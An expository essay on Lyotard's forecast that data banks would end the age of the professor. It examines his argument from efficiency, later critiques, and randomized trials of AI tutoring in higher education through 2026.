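# Lyotard's forecast that data banks would end the age of the professor

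## The 1979 report and the terms it uses

The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard forecast in *The Postmodern Condition* (1979; English translation 1984) that "the age of the Professor" was ending. He argued that once students, the State and universities judge education by its efficiency, networks of data banks can pass on established knowledge as well as a professor can, and students mainly need to learn how to query them. The forecast takes up a few pages in the twelfth of the book's fourteen short chapters. Lyotard spent much of the earlier chapters introducing the terms it uses, and at least one key term, "performativity", now means something else to most readers.

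### The commission

In 1979 Lyotard was in his mid-fifties and taught philosophy at the University of Paris VIII in Vincennes, a radical university the French government set up after the revolts of 1968. He had once been a full-time militant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-François Lyotard*, he gave some fifteen years to revolutionary socialism, first in the group Socialisme ou Barbarie and then in a splinter group, which he left in 1966 after losing his belief in Marxism as an all-embracing theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018), this doubt later widened to every large story of the same kind, and that wider doubt is the theme of the 1979 book.

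Lyotard wrote the book as a commission for the Conseil des universités, a council of the government of Quebec, at the request of its president. He thanked the president, without naming him, for permission to publish it. A report on the aims of higher education by the Conseil des universités (1978) lists Germain Gauthier as president. Lyotard does not explain in his introduction why a university council would want a philosopher's report on knowledge. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2020) gives a mundane reason in *Comment dit-on "Alvin Toffler's The Third Wave (1980)" en français?*, a deflating review of the book. By the late 1970s, he writes, people outside military research and science fiction were beginning to sense that linked computers might soon matter a great deal.

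That is Shalizi's reading, but Lyotard's notes point to another pressure, the growth in student numbers. By the autumn of 1970, between 30 and 40 percent of nineteen-year-olds in Canada had enrolled in higher education, and the number had at least doubled since 1959. In France, the budget for higher education grew between 1968 and 1975 but shrank as a share of national product. Universities in that position had a practical reason to want machines that could do some of the teaching, whatever the Conseil's president had in mind. Lyotard was also thinking of his own workplace. He dedicated the report to a new institute of philosophy at Vincennes, at a moment when he thought the University was "nearing what may be its end".

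### The machines

In 1979, two years before IBM sold its first personal computer, a computer was for most academics a large machine in another building. Lyotard's student of the future does not own one. The student uses an "intelligent terminal", a screen and keyboard with some computing power of its own, to consult distant data banks, much as an earlier student went to the library (which Lyotard counts as a traditional memory bank). The French had a new word, "telematics", for the joining of computers and telecommunications, and in chapter 1 Lyotard lists it among the leading technologies, along with data banks and the perfecting of terminals. He also supposes that IBM obtains a belt of the space around the earth for satellites that house data banks, and asks, "Who will have access to them?"

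His evidence that such machines had reached the classroom is thin. In note 177 he calls it "well known" that Japanese schoolchildren learn to use intelligent terminals, and adds that isolated university and college departments in Canada use them regularly. He gives no source for either statement. In note 176 he refers to essays by Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist of media, and to a French article of 1978 on how to inform oneself. He cites no trial in the notes to chapter 12 in which students learned from a terminal.

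Lyotard had a closer example in television. The French minister of education had taken the unprecedented step of recommending that state-school pupils watch the series *Holocaust*. In a March 1979 interview that Lyotard cites, the minister declared that the schools' attempt to create their own audiovisual tool had failed, and that the first task of education was to teach children how to choose their programmes. This is already close to what Lyotard expected of universities, with a terminal in place of the television set.

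Lyotard took the larger picture from *L'Informatisation de la société* (1978), a report on the computerization of society that two French officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, wrote for the president of France. In note 179 he quotes their view that the advanced countries have already mastered matter, and that their challenge in the coming decades is to build a network of links in which information and organization advance together. He admitted that his own scenario was similar to what people were calling "the computerization of society", but said he offered it in an entirely different spirit. He wanted to know what the network Nora and Minc described would do to knowledge, and who would decide what people could find in it.

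It is not clear how far Lyotard meant all this as a forecast. He warned against putting much faith in futurology, and asked readers to value his hypothesis for clarifying the question of knowledge rather than for predicting the future. Yet he also called it highly credible. He wrote that governments and firms were already acting on it, and that it had a good chance of coming true unless the economy stagnated or fell into a general recession. Given those claims, it is fair to check the hypothesis against what happened later.

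### The vocabulary

Lyotard took the term "language game" from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. It means a kind of speech with its own rules and test of success. If a chemist states that a water sample contains lead, a laboratory can show the statement to be true or false. If an officer orders a retreat, the soldiers may obey or refuse, but it makes no sense for them to reply that the order is false. Lyotard writes that an expert concludes and a philosopher questions, and that his own report mixes the two games "with the result that neither quite succeeds". In his foreword to the English translation, the critic Fredric Jameson emphasizes the contest in Lyotard's version, in which a speaker tries to trump an opponent as a card player takes a trick. This is why Lyotard writes in chapter 12 of making a new "move" or changing the rules.

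Lyotard uses "legitimation" to mean the process that gives someone the right to set rules. He compares a law with a scientific statement. A legislator needs authority to make a law binding on citizens, and whoever requires scientific statements to be consistent and to survive experiment needs authority too. Shalizi interprets the term more narrowly. To legitimate science, on this reading, is to explain why anyone should pursue it, not why it is reliable. The narrow sense is mostly enough for the forecast, where the issue is why a society should pay people to teach and study. Lyotard wanted the wider sense because he held that the right to decide what is true depends on the right to decide what is just.

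Lyotard argues that in modern Europe that authority came from stories, which he calls grand narratives or metanarratives. He examines two at length. The French story, associated with the Enlightenment and the Revolution, is the emancipation of humanity, in which knowledge sets a people free. In this story, the village school teaches arithmetic so that the children of peasants can become citizens. The German story, which Lyotard connects with the founding of the University of Berlin between 1807 and 1810, is the life of the spirit. In it, every science belongs to one growing whole, and even a chemistry student helps the mind, however slightly, come to understand itself. Both stories give the professor an important role, so what happens to them matters to the forecast. Shalizi complains that the selection is narrow. It is odd that a report written for Canadians leaves out Britain and presents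 the United States chiefly as a country that copied the German universities.

"Delegitimation" is the loss of belief in these stories. (Claus Mueller had already written of a "process of delegitimation" in 1973, as Lyotard notes.) Lyotard traces the loss to science itself, for two reasons. First, scientists demand proof of any claim, but the grand narratives used to justify science lack it, since nobody has shown by evidence that history leads to freedom. Second, describing the world doesn't establish what people ought to do. A study may show that pupils in small classes read better without settling whether the State ought to pay for small classes before it pays for hospitals.

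Shalizi finds little here beyond the old distinction between "is" and "ought", in a weak restatement of the sociologist Max Weber. If so, this part of the argument is easy to accept. But Jameson doubts that people have in fact stopped believing in the great stories. He thinks the stories still shape how people think and act without their noticing. If he is right, people may go on resenting a machine in the professor's place long after they stop saying they believe in emancipation.

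Lyotard thought that without these stories, institutions fall back on performativity, his word for efficiency, or the ratio of a system's output to its input. For example, a university might graduate 1,000 students a year with 100 lecturers. If it buys terminals that cost as much as 20 lecturers, keeps 50 of its lecturers, and still graduates 1,000 students, its input falls from 100 units to 70, where a unit is the cost of one lecturer. Each unit then yields about 14.3 graduates instead of 10, so performativity rises by about 43 percent. The university can make this gain without considering whether its graduates are freer or wiser.

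Lyotard had real cases to draw on. In 1970, for instance, Britain's University Grants Committee, which distributed public money among the universities, agreed to take a much stronger part in productivity and specialization and to control building through cost limits. He applied the same measure to research. Experiments require expensive instruments, so those who can pay for them can prove more. Prospect magazine quotes his line "No money, no proof". He did not welcome this. In his introduction, he wrote that decision makers who apply the test of efficiency to every language game bring a certain level of terror, because whatever they cannot measure on the common scale has to disappear.

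The word "performativity" is easily confused with "performative", the English philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that brings about what it states. When a rector declares at a ceremony that the university is open, the declaration opens it. In note 30 Lyotard explains that he uses "performativity" in "the new current sense of efficiency measured according to an input/output ratio", and his forecast about professors relies only on this sense. But he also writes that Austin's concept will reappear in association with the term, which makes the two easier to confuse. Shalizi strongly suspects that many readers missed the difference, and points out that the book looks far more radical to anyone who reads Austin's sense into it. Jameson's foreword gives this suspicion some support, because it uses Austin's performative to explain Lyotard's account of science.

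### Lyotard's later view

The report became one of the biggest philosophical bestsellers of its time, according to *Lyotard's Interviews on Les Immatériaux* (Broeckmann and Meijide Casas, 2024), and it helped bring Lyotard an invitation to devise an exhibition at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. Lyotard did not share the public's enthusiasm. He told the philosopher Jacques Derrida in October 1984 that his latest book, *The Differend* (1983), cancelled all his earlier works, which were only sketches and rather bad ones. When Derrida objected that Lyotard was not the best judge, Lyotard replied that he was probably the worst.

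That remark was about all his writing up to then, including the 1979 report. The historian Perry Anderson, in *The Origins of Postmodernity* (1998), records a harsher verdict on the report itself. Lyotard confessed that he knew very little about the science he had written about, and that he had made up stories and referred to books he had not read. He called the report "simply the worst of all my books". The confession most undermines the chapters on physics and mathematics. Chapter 12 draws more on universities, which Lyotard knew firsthand, but his admission is still a reason not to rely on what he says about Japanese schoolchildren.

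Lyotard kept more of the argument than these judgements suggest. In *Resistances* (1995), a conversation with Sergio Benvenuto held in Paris in May 1994, he called "postmodern" a dangerous word because many people had taken it to name an age after modernity. He still maintained that the great tale of emancipation was no longer credible. In its place he saw a system with no purpose beyond its own development, which nobody, not even the president of the United States, could direct. He granted that the system was efficient and that living conditions in the developed countries had improved over fifty years. He said his view of it was melancholic rather than negative, because he belonged to a generation that no longer had hope.

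## The argument from efficiency to the end of the professor

In the chapter before the forecast, which is about research, Lyotard argues that those who finance science buy scientists and instruments to increase their power, not to find the truth. Chapter 12 applies the same reasoning to teaching. He adapts a formula from the study of mass communication (who says what to whom, through what channel, with what effect) to ask who teaches at a university, what, to whom, by what medium, in what form and with what effect. His answers cover budgets, adult education and teamwork, but the argument can be reduced to six premises.

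1. Society is a system, and people judge higher education by how much it adds to that system's performance.
2. Universities must therefore supply skills, and no longer ideals.
3. Students, the State and the universities themselves now ask of knowledge "What use is it?" where they once asked "Is it true?"
4. Machines can pass on established knowledge as competently as a professor can.
5. Replacing teachers with machines seems intolerable only to people who still hold a grand narrative, and such narratives are probably no longer the main reason why people seek knowledge.
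6. Invention takes imagination, and at this a professor is no better than an interdisciplinary team.

He concludes that the age of the Professor is ending.

Lyotard's opening premise holds only if one takes the performance of the "supposed social system" as the standard, as systems theorists do. Two chapters later he attacks the best known of these theorists, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. But the argument requires only that the people with the money act as if society were one large machine, so rejecting that picture is not enough to refute it. Lyotard has some evidence that they do act this way. He writes that almost nowhere did teachers have the power to decide their institution's budget, and that they could only share out what others had assigned to them, as the last step in the process.

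Some of the skills help a country compete in the world, and he expects priority for any discipline useful to telematics, from computer science to linguistics and logic. The rest keep the society itself running, which takes "so many doctors, so many teachers in a given discipline, so many engineers". Universities used to meet this second need by teaching a general model of life, usually justified by the story of emancipation, but now they train people to fill posts. The students change too. Besides future professionals and technicians, he counts many others in the arts and human sciences who are really unemployed, though the statistics on job seekers omit them. He also expects working adults to return for retraining and to take their knowledge "à la carte".

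In the last sentence of the chapter, Lyotard says that delegitimation and "the predominance of the performance criterion" are "sounding the knell of the ...". He mentions memory banks only after these two causes, as something the professor cannot outdo, though it is easy to misremember the sentence as a claim about computers. If the University of Berlin had been given a working data bank in 1810, on his account it would have gained a better library and kept its professors, because lectures were meant to draw students into the life of the spirit. So a machine threatens professors only once the people who pay for teaching want only what the machine can supply.

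He also hedges more than the word "knell" suggests. Machines can take over teaching "to the extent that" learning can be translated into computer language and memory banks can replace the traditional teacher. He describes what some people find intolerable as the "partial replacement" of teachers. He proposes to replace only a narrow kind of teaching, a lecture to silent students whose questions are saved for a class that an assistant runs. His closing sentence omits all of these qualifications.

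### What a cost per pass counts

An invented example shows how the standard of efficiency and the competence of machines together favor replacing lectures. A university teaches an introductory course to 300 students. With lectures, the course costs $120,000 and 80 percent of the students pass, which makes 240 passes at $500 each. With terminals, it costs $30,000 and 78 percent pass, which makes 234 passes at about $128 each. Teaching by terminal is slightly worse but almost four times as efficient. An administrator who looks only at the cost per pass will choose the terminals, even without thinking the lectures are bad.

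But the ratio would also favour terminals that taught hardly anyone. At $30,000, the terminals would cost less per pass than the lectures, at $500, even if 239 of the 300 students failed. No university would accept that. It would set a minimum pass rate first, and it would need a reason other than the ratio for doing so.

The ratio also doesn't settle the original case. The lectures cost $90,000 more and get six more students through, which is $15,000 for each extra pass. Whether that is too much depends on what a pass is worth, and to whom. If the course is anatomy and the country is short of nurses, $15,000 may be cheap. The figures also leave out whether the students still know the material a year later, whether the examiners happened to choose questions that suited teaching by terminal, and what else the lecturer did, such as noticing that a student had stopped coming.

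Lyotard saw this difficulty. He writes that the users of this machinery have "no metalanguage or metanarrative" in which to state its final goal and correct use, even though they can improve its performance. But this weakens his forecast more than he admits. If efficiency cannot determine which output to count, the professor's future depends partly on what people decide to count, and some of the possible choices would favour the professor.

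### The job and the figure

"The Professor" can mean two things. The English translation capitalizes the word when it names the age that is ending, but not when it describes the professor who is no more competent than a memory bank.

In one sense, a professor is an employee who lectures and sets and marks examinations, and a university could employ fewer of them if machines did part of the work. In the other sense, the Professor is a figure whose authority rests on a grand narrative. Lyotard here links the German narrative to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian official behind the University of Berlin. In that narrative, only the philosophers at the top of the system see how the sciences fit together. A chemistry professor in such a university knows chemistry and can also draw on the whole system to explain why chemistry deserves a student's time.

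A country could employ twice as many lecturers as it did in 1979 and still have lost the figure of the professor, if students regard their lecturers as trainers who help them get a certificate. Lyotard's premises about skills, usefulness and lost narratives are enough to end that figure, even without computers. The job would end only if machines could also teach as well as people do, for less money. Since the hedges in chapter 12 all concern replacing teachers with machines, the closing sentence makes the most sense as a claim about the figure, though some jobs would probably be lost too.

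Lyotard is more definite about how the work will change. He writes that institutions all over the world are separating the teaching of professional skills from the encouragement of "imaginative" minds. Most students are there for professional skills, which a university can teach through simplified channels on a mass scale. A few work in small groups, in conditions of "aristocratic egalitarianism", meaning that members treat one another as equals and admit hardly anyone else. His model is the "invisible college", a term he takes from Derek de Solla Price's study of how scientists communicate, where it refers to a stable network of at most about a hundred selected members. He adds that it matters little whether such groups officially belong to a university.

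On this forecast, most of the lost jobs would be in the mass channels, where a data bank can serve 3,000 students for little more than it costs to serve 300. Some scholars would keep a place in the small groups, but as members of a team. Lyotard did not admire this arrangement, and he thought that separating research completely from teaching was probably counterproductive even by purely functional standards.

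### Nuyen's objection

In *Lyotard on the Death of the Professor*, the philosopher A. T. Nuyen (1992) accepts much of this picture but denies that it leads to the end of the professor. Nuyen reads Lyotard as arguing that no single story can justify all the others, so each has to justify itself from within. Lyotard ties the professor's role to providing an overarching story, so he expects the professor to disappear along with that story. Nuyen replies that justifying a story from within is also work, and that only a professor can do it.

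Law students no longer learn from a philosophy of history why precedent should bind a judge. Someone who knows the practice has to show them, in legal terms, what precedent does for the people who rely on it and when a court should abandon it. If a single grand narrative used to justify every subject, its loss may leave more of this explaining to do, since each subject now needs its own justification.

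So the objection succeeds against anyone who infers the end of professors from the end of grand narratives alone. Its word "only" is harder to defend. In chapter 13 Lyotard writes that the question of legitimacy arises within science itself. Whoever receives a proof asks what it is worth and answers with a further argument, which others then question in the same way. A journal's referee or an industrial research team can take part in that exchange, and a practising judge can explain precedent. Even if someone is needed to defend the law of precedent, a university that counts passes has no reason to pay for that defence unless it produces more passes.

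Nuyen returned to the question in a 1995 essay, where he suggests that the forecast applies only to one kind of professor, the Hegelian guardian of truth who declares with absolute authority what counts as knowledge. He argues that a grand narrative requires obedience, so its collapse should make room for teaching, and for professors who inspire students and think up new viewpoints. He thus concedes that the guardian of truth will disappear, and proposes a more attractive job for professors. But Lyotard had already provided for something like this job in his small groups, and it is not clear that a ministry trying to control costs would fund more than a few people to do it.

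### Whether Lyotard welcomed the change

Chapter 12 is so neutral in tone that a reader could think Lyotard favoured the change he forecast. Simons (2022), in *Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience*, argues against this reading. According to Simons, Lyotard's book is mainly about what replaced the grand narratives, and Lyotard worried that the demand for performance would exclude every kind of knowledge that did not meet it.

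The text supports Simons. Lyotard observes that decision makers give no credence to experiments in teaching, institutions and values because they see little operational value in them. He thinks this is a mistake, since such experiments offer "an escape from functionalism", and he expects networks outside the university to take responsibility for them. He taught at Vincennes, itself an experiment, so this sounds like regret. But he didn't regret everything he foresaw. In a note to his passage on adult education, he reports from personal experience that many departments at Vincennes already worked this way. Adults came there to improve their chances of promotion, and also to widen their horizons and put their experience into words.

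In the next chapter, Lyotard argues against efficiency as the aim of science. He writes that a scientist working on a proof looks for counterexamples and paradoxes, and that efficiency comes as an extra, sometimes late, "when the grant givers finally decide to take an interest in the case". He adds that complete control of a system would lower its performance. He illustrates this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which an emperor orders a perfectly accurate map of the empire and ruins the country, because the whole population has to work on it.

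In chapter 14 Lyotard grants the performance criterion some advantages. It rules out metaphysics and fables, and it makes people answer for the rules they follow as well as for what they assert. But he also returns to the terror he warned of in his introduction, which he now defines as efficiency gained by threatening to exclude a player from the game. The player falls silent or agrees, though no one has refuted him. For example, a department might drop a line of research because its funders have threatened to close the department.

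The book ends with a choice between two uses of computers. They could become the "dream" instrument for controlling the market, and knowledge along with it, or they could give groups of citizens the information they usually lack when they discuss the rules they live by. Lyotard says the way to bring about the second is in principle quite simple: "give the public free access to the memory and ...". He opposed the rule of efficiency but did not want the old Professor back. He asks for no protection for professors and gives them no special part in the remedy.

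### Efficiency as a standard since 1979

New Zealand was an early test of the efficiency premise. In the reforms after the 1984 change of government, students became "consumers", universities became "providers", and officials talked of inputs, outputs and throughputs. Yet by the late 1990s machines had not replaced many academics there. A country can evidently judge universities by efficiency for years without eliminating professors, at least while it has no machine that can do the teaching.

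By the autumn of 2026 universities had such a machine, or one close enough for many of them to try. That September, Royer argued in *The Rise of the Chatbot Professor* that universities had been "structurally compatible with the chatbot" well before any chatbot arrived. The essay starts from *The Culture of Narcissism*, which the American historian Christopher Lasch published in the same year as Lyotard's forecast. Lasch described people who depend on constant admiration and cannot bear judgement. Royer thinks universities began to serve such people once they measured success by student satisfaction, engagement and retention. In Royer's account, teaching became a service that provided reassurance. Lecturers who reassured students received good evaluations in return, and a chatbot can reassure students at any hour.

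This account agrees with Lyotard that the standard came before the machine, but differs about the output. He expected universities to produce skills, and a university that produces satisfied students may be doing badly at that. Simons mentions two further measures, the number of degrees and the salaries of graduates. The four measures may favour different kinds of teaching. Royer offers an interpretation without figures, and grades might have risen for reasons unrelated to narcissism. Still, the essay shows that the efficiency premise leaves open what universities will maximize, and that choice could decide whether they keep their lecturers.

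According to *System Failure (?)* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Technophany*, Lyotard believed that, after the grand narratives, no alternative remained to the liberal democratic capitalist system and its principle of performativity. The article applies his own later method of reading certain events as "signs of history" and argues that recent events have exposed such faults in the system that nobody can hold this view any longer. It also finds that events have confirmed much of what he wrote about the growing influence of technology on social and political life. For the forecast about professors, this confirmation matters more than the criticism, because a ministry can keep measuring graduates per dollar even as the political order around it weakens. The criticism does, however, remove any suggestion that universities have no choice in the matter.

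Lyotard's premise about who objects to machines has held up less well, although Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026) do fit it. In *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, they judge language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, against Humboldt's ideal of the university, where professors and students produced knowledge together and learned to reason as citizens. They concede that universities rarely lived up to this ideal. Their objection draws on both of Lyotard's grand narratives, the life of the spirit and the emancipation of the people.

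Lyotard claims that only believers in a grand narrative will mind the replacement of professors by machines. *Bullshit universities* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) objects for a different reason, calling it "profoundly misguided" to replace human teachers with AI because of the nature of what AI systems put out. Even a minister who believed in no grand narrative and cared only about efficiency would object to teaching that produced incompetent graduates. Lyotard's claim therefore depends on the machines being competent, which he could not have established in 1979.

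Lindebaum and colleagues argue that when universities adopt language models, control over knowledge passes to the companies that own the systems. These companies, which they call "Big EdTech", decide how the systems work and protect them with intellectual property rights. Academics and students, who used to create knowledge, are then reduced in their view to "epistemic consumers" of it. Other scholars have proposed that academics should move from producing knowledge to verifying it, or from instructing students to facilitating their learning. Lindebaum and colleagues ask whose knowledge academics would then be verifying. They suspect that the companies need universities mainly for their reputation, and might treat them as rivals once customers trust the product. This last point is speculation, and the paper is a political analysis that doesn't measure who controls what. But it draws attention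 to the interests of whoever owns the memory bank, which chapter 12 hardly considers. In that chapter, the State, the student and the university judge the teaching.

Public ownership might not be a complete answer. Simons argues that performativity in Lyotard's sense is older than capitalism, which is only its latest form. A government could run a language model to make degrees cheaper as easily as a company could run one for profit. Free access to a privately owned model may also fall short of Lyotard's call to open the data banks. He wanted the public to have the stored information itself, so that people who disputed a rule could all work from the same facts. Someone who questions such a model gets an answer but may be unable to inspect the records behind it.

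## Whether machines can pass on knowledge as well as a professor

In chapter 12, Lyotard says machines can take over teaching to the extent that learning can be translated into computer language, but he doesn't estimate how much of it can be. He had been bolder in chapter 1, where he predicted that people would abandon any knowledge they could not translate into "quantities of information", the only form in which he thought it could enter the new channels.

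Suppose a data bank can hold the dose of every drug but not the knack of calming a frightened patient. Chapter 12 implies that a nursing school still needs a person to teach the knack, but chapter 1 implies that the school will eventually drop it, leaving a course the data bank can cover in full. The forecast is hard to refute because, even if a critic finds something a machine can't teach, universities might stop teaching it.

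Lyotard also forecast an "exteriorization" of knowledge, meaning that knowledge would increasingly exist outside the person who knows it. He expected the old principle that learning something also forms the learner's mind to become obsolete. Krzykawski (2021), in *Pour un nouveau rapport sur le savoir à l’âge de l’automatisation*, quotes this passage at length and praises its lucidity. He thinks the long quarrel over the word "postmodern" missed the book's essential point, the tie between knowledge and technology, and he rereads computerization as a step toward general automation. Lyotard's text gives this reading some support, since Lyotard expected automata to take over the work of regulating society from administrators. Krzykawski regrets that Lyotard then obscured the diagnosis with the vague idea of language games. The article is a work of philosophy and doesn't examine whether automated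 teaching works.

Shalizi thinks Lyotard misjudged how computerization would happen. Lyotard appears to have expected that people would represent knowledge in a form computers could process, as AI researchers then hoped to do. Shalizi admits that the text is ambiguous and that many others expected the same. Instead, computers came to store a text as a string of characters, without representing its meaning or, often, its grammar. They find texts largely by the words they contain and the links between pages.

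If Shalizi is right, the prediction in chapter 1 loses its main support. A university can put a poem or a lecture on Hegel online without translating it, so nobody has to abandon it. But the objection also weakens the claim that machines can pass on knowledge as well as a professor. Computerization was easy partly because it left out the explaining. A student can find the page on Hegel with a search engine but still has to make sense of it, as in a library.

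Shalizi drafted his review in 2020, before language models reached most classrooms. A student who is lost on the page about Hegel can now ask a model for plainer words, an example, and an explanation of why the example fits. Nobody had to write Hegel out in a formal language first. Training on ordinary text produces a very large set of numbers, which the model uses to compose its answers. In a sense, the translation Lyotard expected has taken place, though a machine did it and people can't easily read the result. Philosophers dispute whether those numbers capture any meaning, but the forecast depends more on whether students learn.

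### Recorded lectures

The first large test came before language models, with the massive open online courses of the 2010s, which offered university lectures and quizzes to anyone with an internet connection. They look like the mass channel Lyotard described, except that they kept the lecture in recorded form, while he doubted that teaching needed a lecture at all. The blog post *The Lecture as pre- Postmodern Relic (Jean-François Lyotard)* reprints his passage on the subject.

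Most people who enrolled in the courses did not finish them. That is weak evidence against the teaching, since enrolling was usually free and many people only wanted to look around. *The impact of generative AI on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* gives a better reason for doubt. It says the courses widened access somewhat but often fell short of their promise, partly because students had little practice or personal support.

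Giving students computers and internet connections has not consistently raised their achievement, according to earlier research summarized in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Programs that adapt to a student's level, or offer targeted practice with immediate feedback, have done better, particularly in mathematics. So the terminal connected to a data bank that Lyotard described was probably not enough without something that responded to students' mistakes.

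### Trials of AI tutors

A language model can respond to a student's mistakes, but it can also do the student's work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied both possibilities in high-school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). Some students practiced with ordinary GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, some with a version that gave hints and withheld the answers, and some without AI.

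KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary version solved 48 percent more practice problems than the group without AI, then scored 17 percent worse on a test of the same topic. Students with the hints solved 127 percent more and did no better or worse on the test. Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower scores to students using the ordinary version as a "crutch". Models have improved enormously since then, but that may not help, because a student can copy from a better model just as easily.

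Something similar may have happened outside experiments. In a June 2026 preprint described by FutureEd, Rismanchian and colleagues compared students' mathematics before and after ChatGPT's release. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by roughly 25 percent in supervised exams, while students got more word problems right in unsupervised settings. Their graphing, which ChatGPT was less able to do for them, did not decline. The researchers could not confirm which students had used AI, so the evidence is only suggestive.

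Contractor and Reyes got a happier result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They allowed about half of the students to use AI. All of the students then took a test without it. Those who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 would move a student in the middle of a class of 100 past about 12 classmates.)

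On a second test a week later, again without AI, the lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which chance could more easily explain. Some students also broke the rules on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. How students used the tool seems to have mattered. Those who mainly asked for explanations still had an advantage after a week, while those who had the AI write for them did not. But the students chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to begin with.

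Neither trial compares a machine with a teacher. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in a college physics course, reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They randomly assigned students to an AI tutor or to a class where students worked actively on problems, which is a harder standard to beat than the lecture to silent students that Lyotard discussed. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, which summarizes the trial, the students with the AI tutor learned more in less time and reported more engagement and motivation. The researchers had designed that tutor carefully, so the result doesn't extend to just any chatbot.

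In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) designed much less of the teaching themselves. They gave 13 AI tutors two short sets of instructions and let them plan the lesson, teach by typed chat and write the practice problems. The lessons covered the GRE, a test that many American graduate schools use for admission. The 2,383 participants took a test, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterward they took a second test with new questions.

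People with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than people who watched the videos, or between one and a half and two extra right answers out of 27. Human tutoring did better than AI tutoring by about half a point. Northcutt and colleagues counted the two as equivalent if the plausible difference was within about four points either way, which it was. The two were also equivalent on the quantitative questions alone. They could not show equivalence on the verbal questions, where the average for human tutoring was higher in all three areas.

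They also calculated the cost of each percentage point of improvement. It was about half a cent for the cheapest AI tutor and $4.81 for a human tutor at a reference price of $75 an hour. This measure is almost exactly what Lyotard meant by performativity. The figure omits some costs, such as building and supporting the software, but a gap of more than 900 to 1 leaves plenty of room for them.

Still, the study supports a narrower claim than Lyotard's. It measured learning only right after the session, so nobody knows how much of that learning lasted. It also had no group that practiced GRE problems alone. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who practiced alone did as well on the test as students with the hint-giving tutor, so some of the gain may have come from the practice rather than the teaching. Handshake, the company whose platform the study ran on, also funded it.

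*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the conditions of an actual course. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Teachers designed AI tools for their own classes. Some built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others had the AI play a client whom students had to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term, and compared exam results with those of earlier years. Students sat the exams without AI, typically on paper and under supervision. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers counted by student and by 0.26 when they counted by class.

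This is good evidence for using AI alongside a professor, but it doesn't show that AI would do as well without one, because every class kept its teacher. Li and colleagues credit the result to the teachers' knowledge of their own students. They may be right, but the trial didn't test that explanation, because it had no group of classes with a standard tool. It also found no detectable change in student satisfaction. A university that judged teaching by course evaluations, as Royer thinks many do, would have concluded that the tools made no difference.

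Together, the trials support Lyotard for short stretches of well-defined material, especially in mathematics and physics. None of them followed students through a whole course or degree taught only by a machine.

### What a machine might leave out

Sparrow and Flenady would not expect a course taught by a machine to go well. They accept that students can memorize facts from a reliable machine as easily as from a person, but they argue that learning facts depends on skills. A history student, for example, has to know how to read a source before a textbook is much use. People learn such skills by watching someone who has them, practicing, and being corrected by that person. Their best example is writing. They hold that people often find out what they think by choosing the words, so a student who only prompts an AI may never have a definite thought to compare with its answer.

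Sparrow and Flenady's second argument is that a good teacher shows what it is like to care about a subject. A student who sees someone admirable take trouble over a proof can imagine becoming that sort of person. Their third argument is that education is social. In a seminar, students learn to give and take criticism, and they gain confidence when others treat them as people whose reasons count. Sparrow and Flenady ask why a student should take an essay seriously if a machine sets and marks it and nobody else takes it seriously.

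An obvious reply is that books can't do these things either, and no one wants to ban them. Sparrow and Flenady answer that a book has an author who stands behind the words and whom readers can blame if they are false, while an AI system's designers may never see what it writes. The difference is real, but it concerns whom a student can hold responsible, and a student can learn correct algebra from an anonymous worksheet.

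There is evidence against the argument about skills even in surgery, Sparrow and Flenady's own example of a skill that one cannot learn from an AI. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of trials in simulated surgery, pooled four studies with 268 participants. Experts rated the technique of AI-taught participants slightly higher than that of expert-taught participants. The certainty of the evidence is low, the AI-taught group reported more unhelpful mental strain, and the trainees worked on simulators rather than patients. But a simulator can measure what a trainee does and give feedback on it, so even some manual skill is translatable in Lyotard's sense.

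The trainees did not want to give up their teachers. In one such trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 22 of the 23 medical students taught by the AI said they would prefer to learn from both the AI and a human expert.

The arguments from example and from company are harder to test, because a GRE score doesn't measure whether someone has come to love mathematics. They are also more convincing about a seminar of twelve than about a lecture to 300, where few students get much recognition. Sparrow and Flenady know this, and they blame governments and universities for large classes, insecure teaching posts and routine assessment, which made human teaching more mechanical and so easier to replace. They want universities to spend money on smaller classes instead.

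Sun (2026), in *What's Old Is New*, adapted the tutorials of Oxford and Cambridge for an introductory probability course because language models had made homework answers easy to get. In an Oxford or Cambridge tutorial, a tutor discusses problems with one to six students. Sun's tutorials improved learning in a randomized experiment. A university could therefore respond to AI by hiring more teachers, if it were willing to pay them.

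Sparrow and Flenady regard the promise that AI will only assist teachers as a "Trojan Horse", because institutions tend to replace people as soon as a machine is cheaper. So they agree with much of Lyotard's forecast, even though they are among the firmest opponents of automated teaching. They say a machine leaves out example and recognition, the sort of thing that chapter 1 expects people to abandon.

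### The job since 1979

So far, universities have not replaced many of their teachers. In the United States, the number of college and university teachers more than doubled in the four decades after 1979, to about 1.5 million. Student numbers grew as well, and nearly all of this growth came before language models. The figures are therefore evidence against data banks and recorded lectures as replacements for teachers, but not yet against AI tutors.

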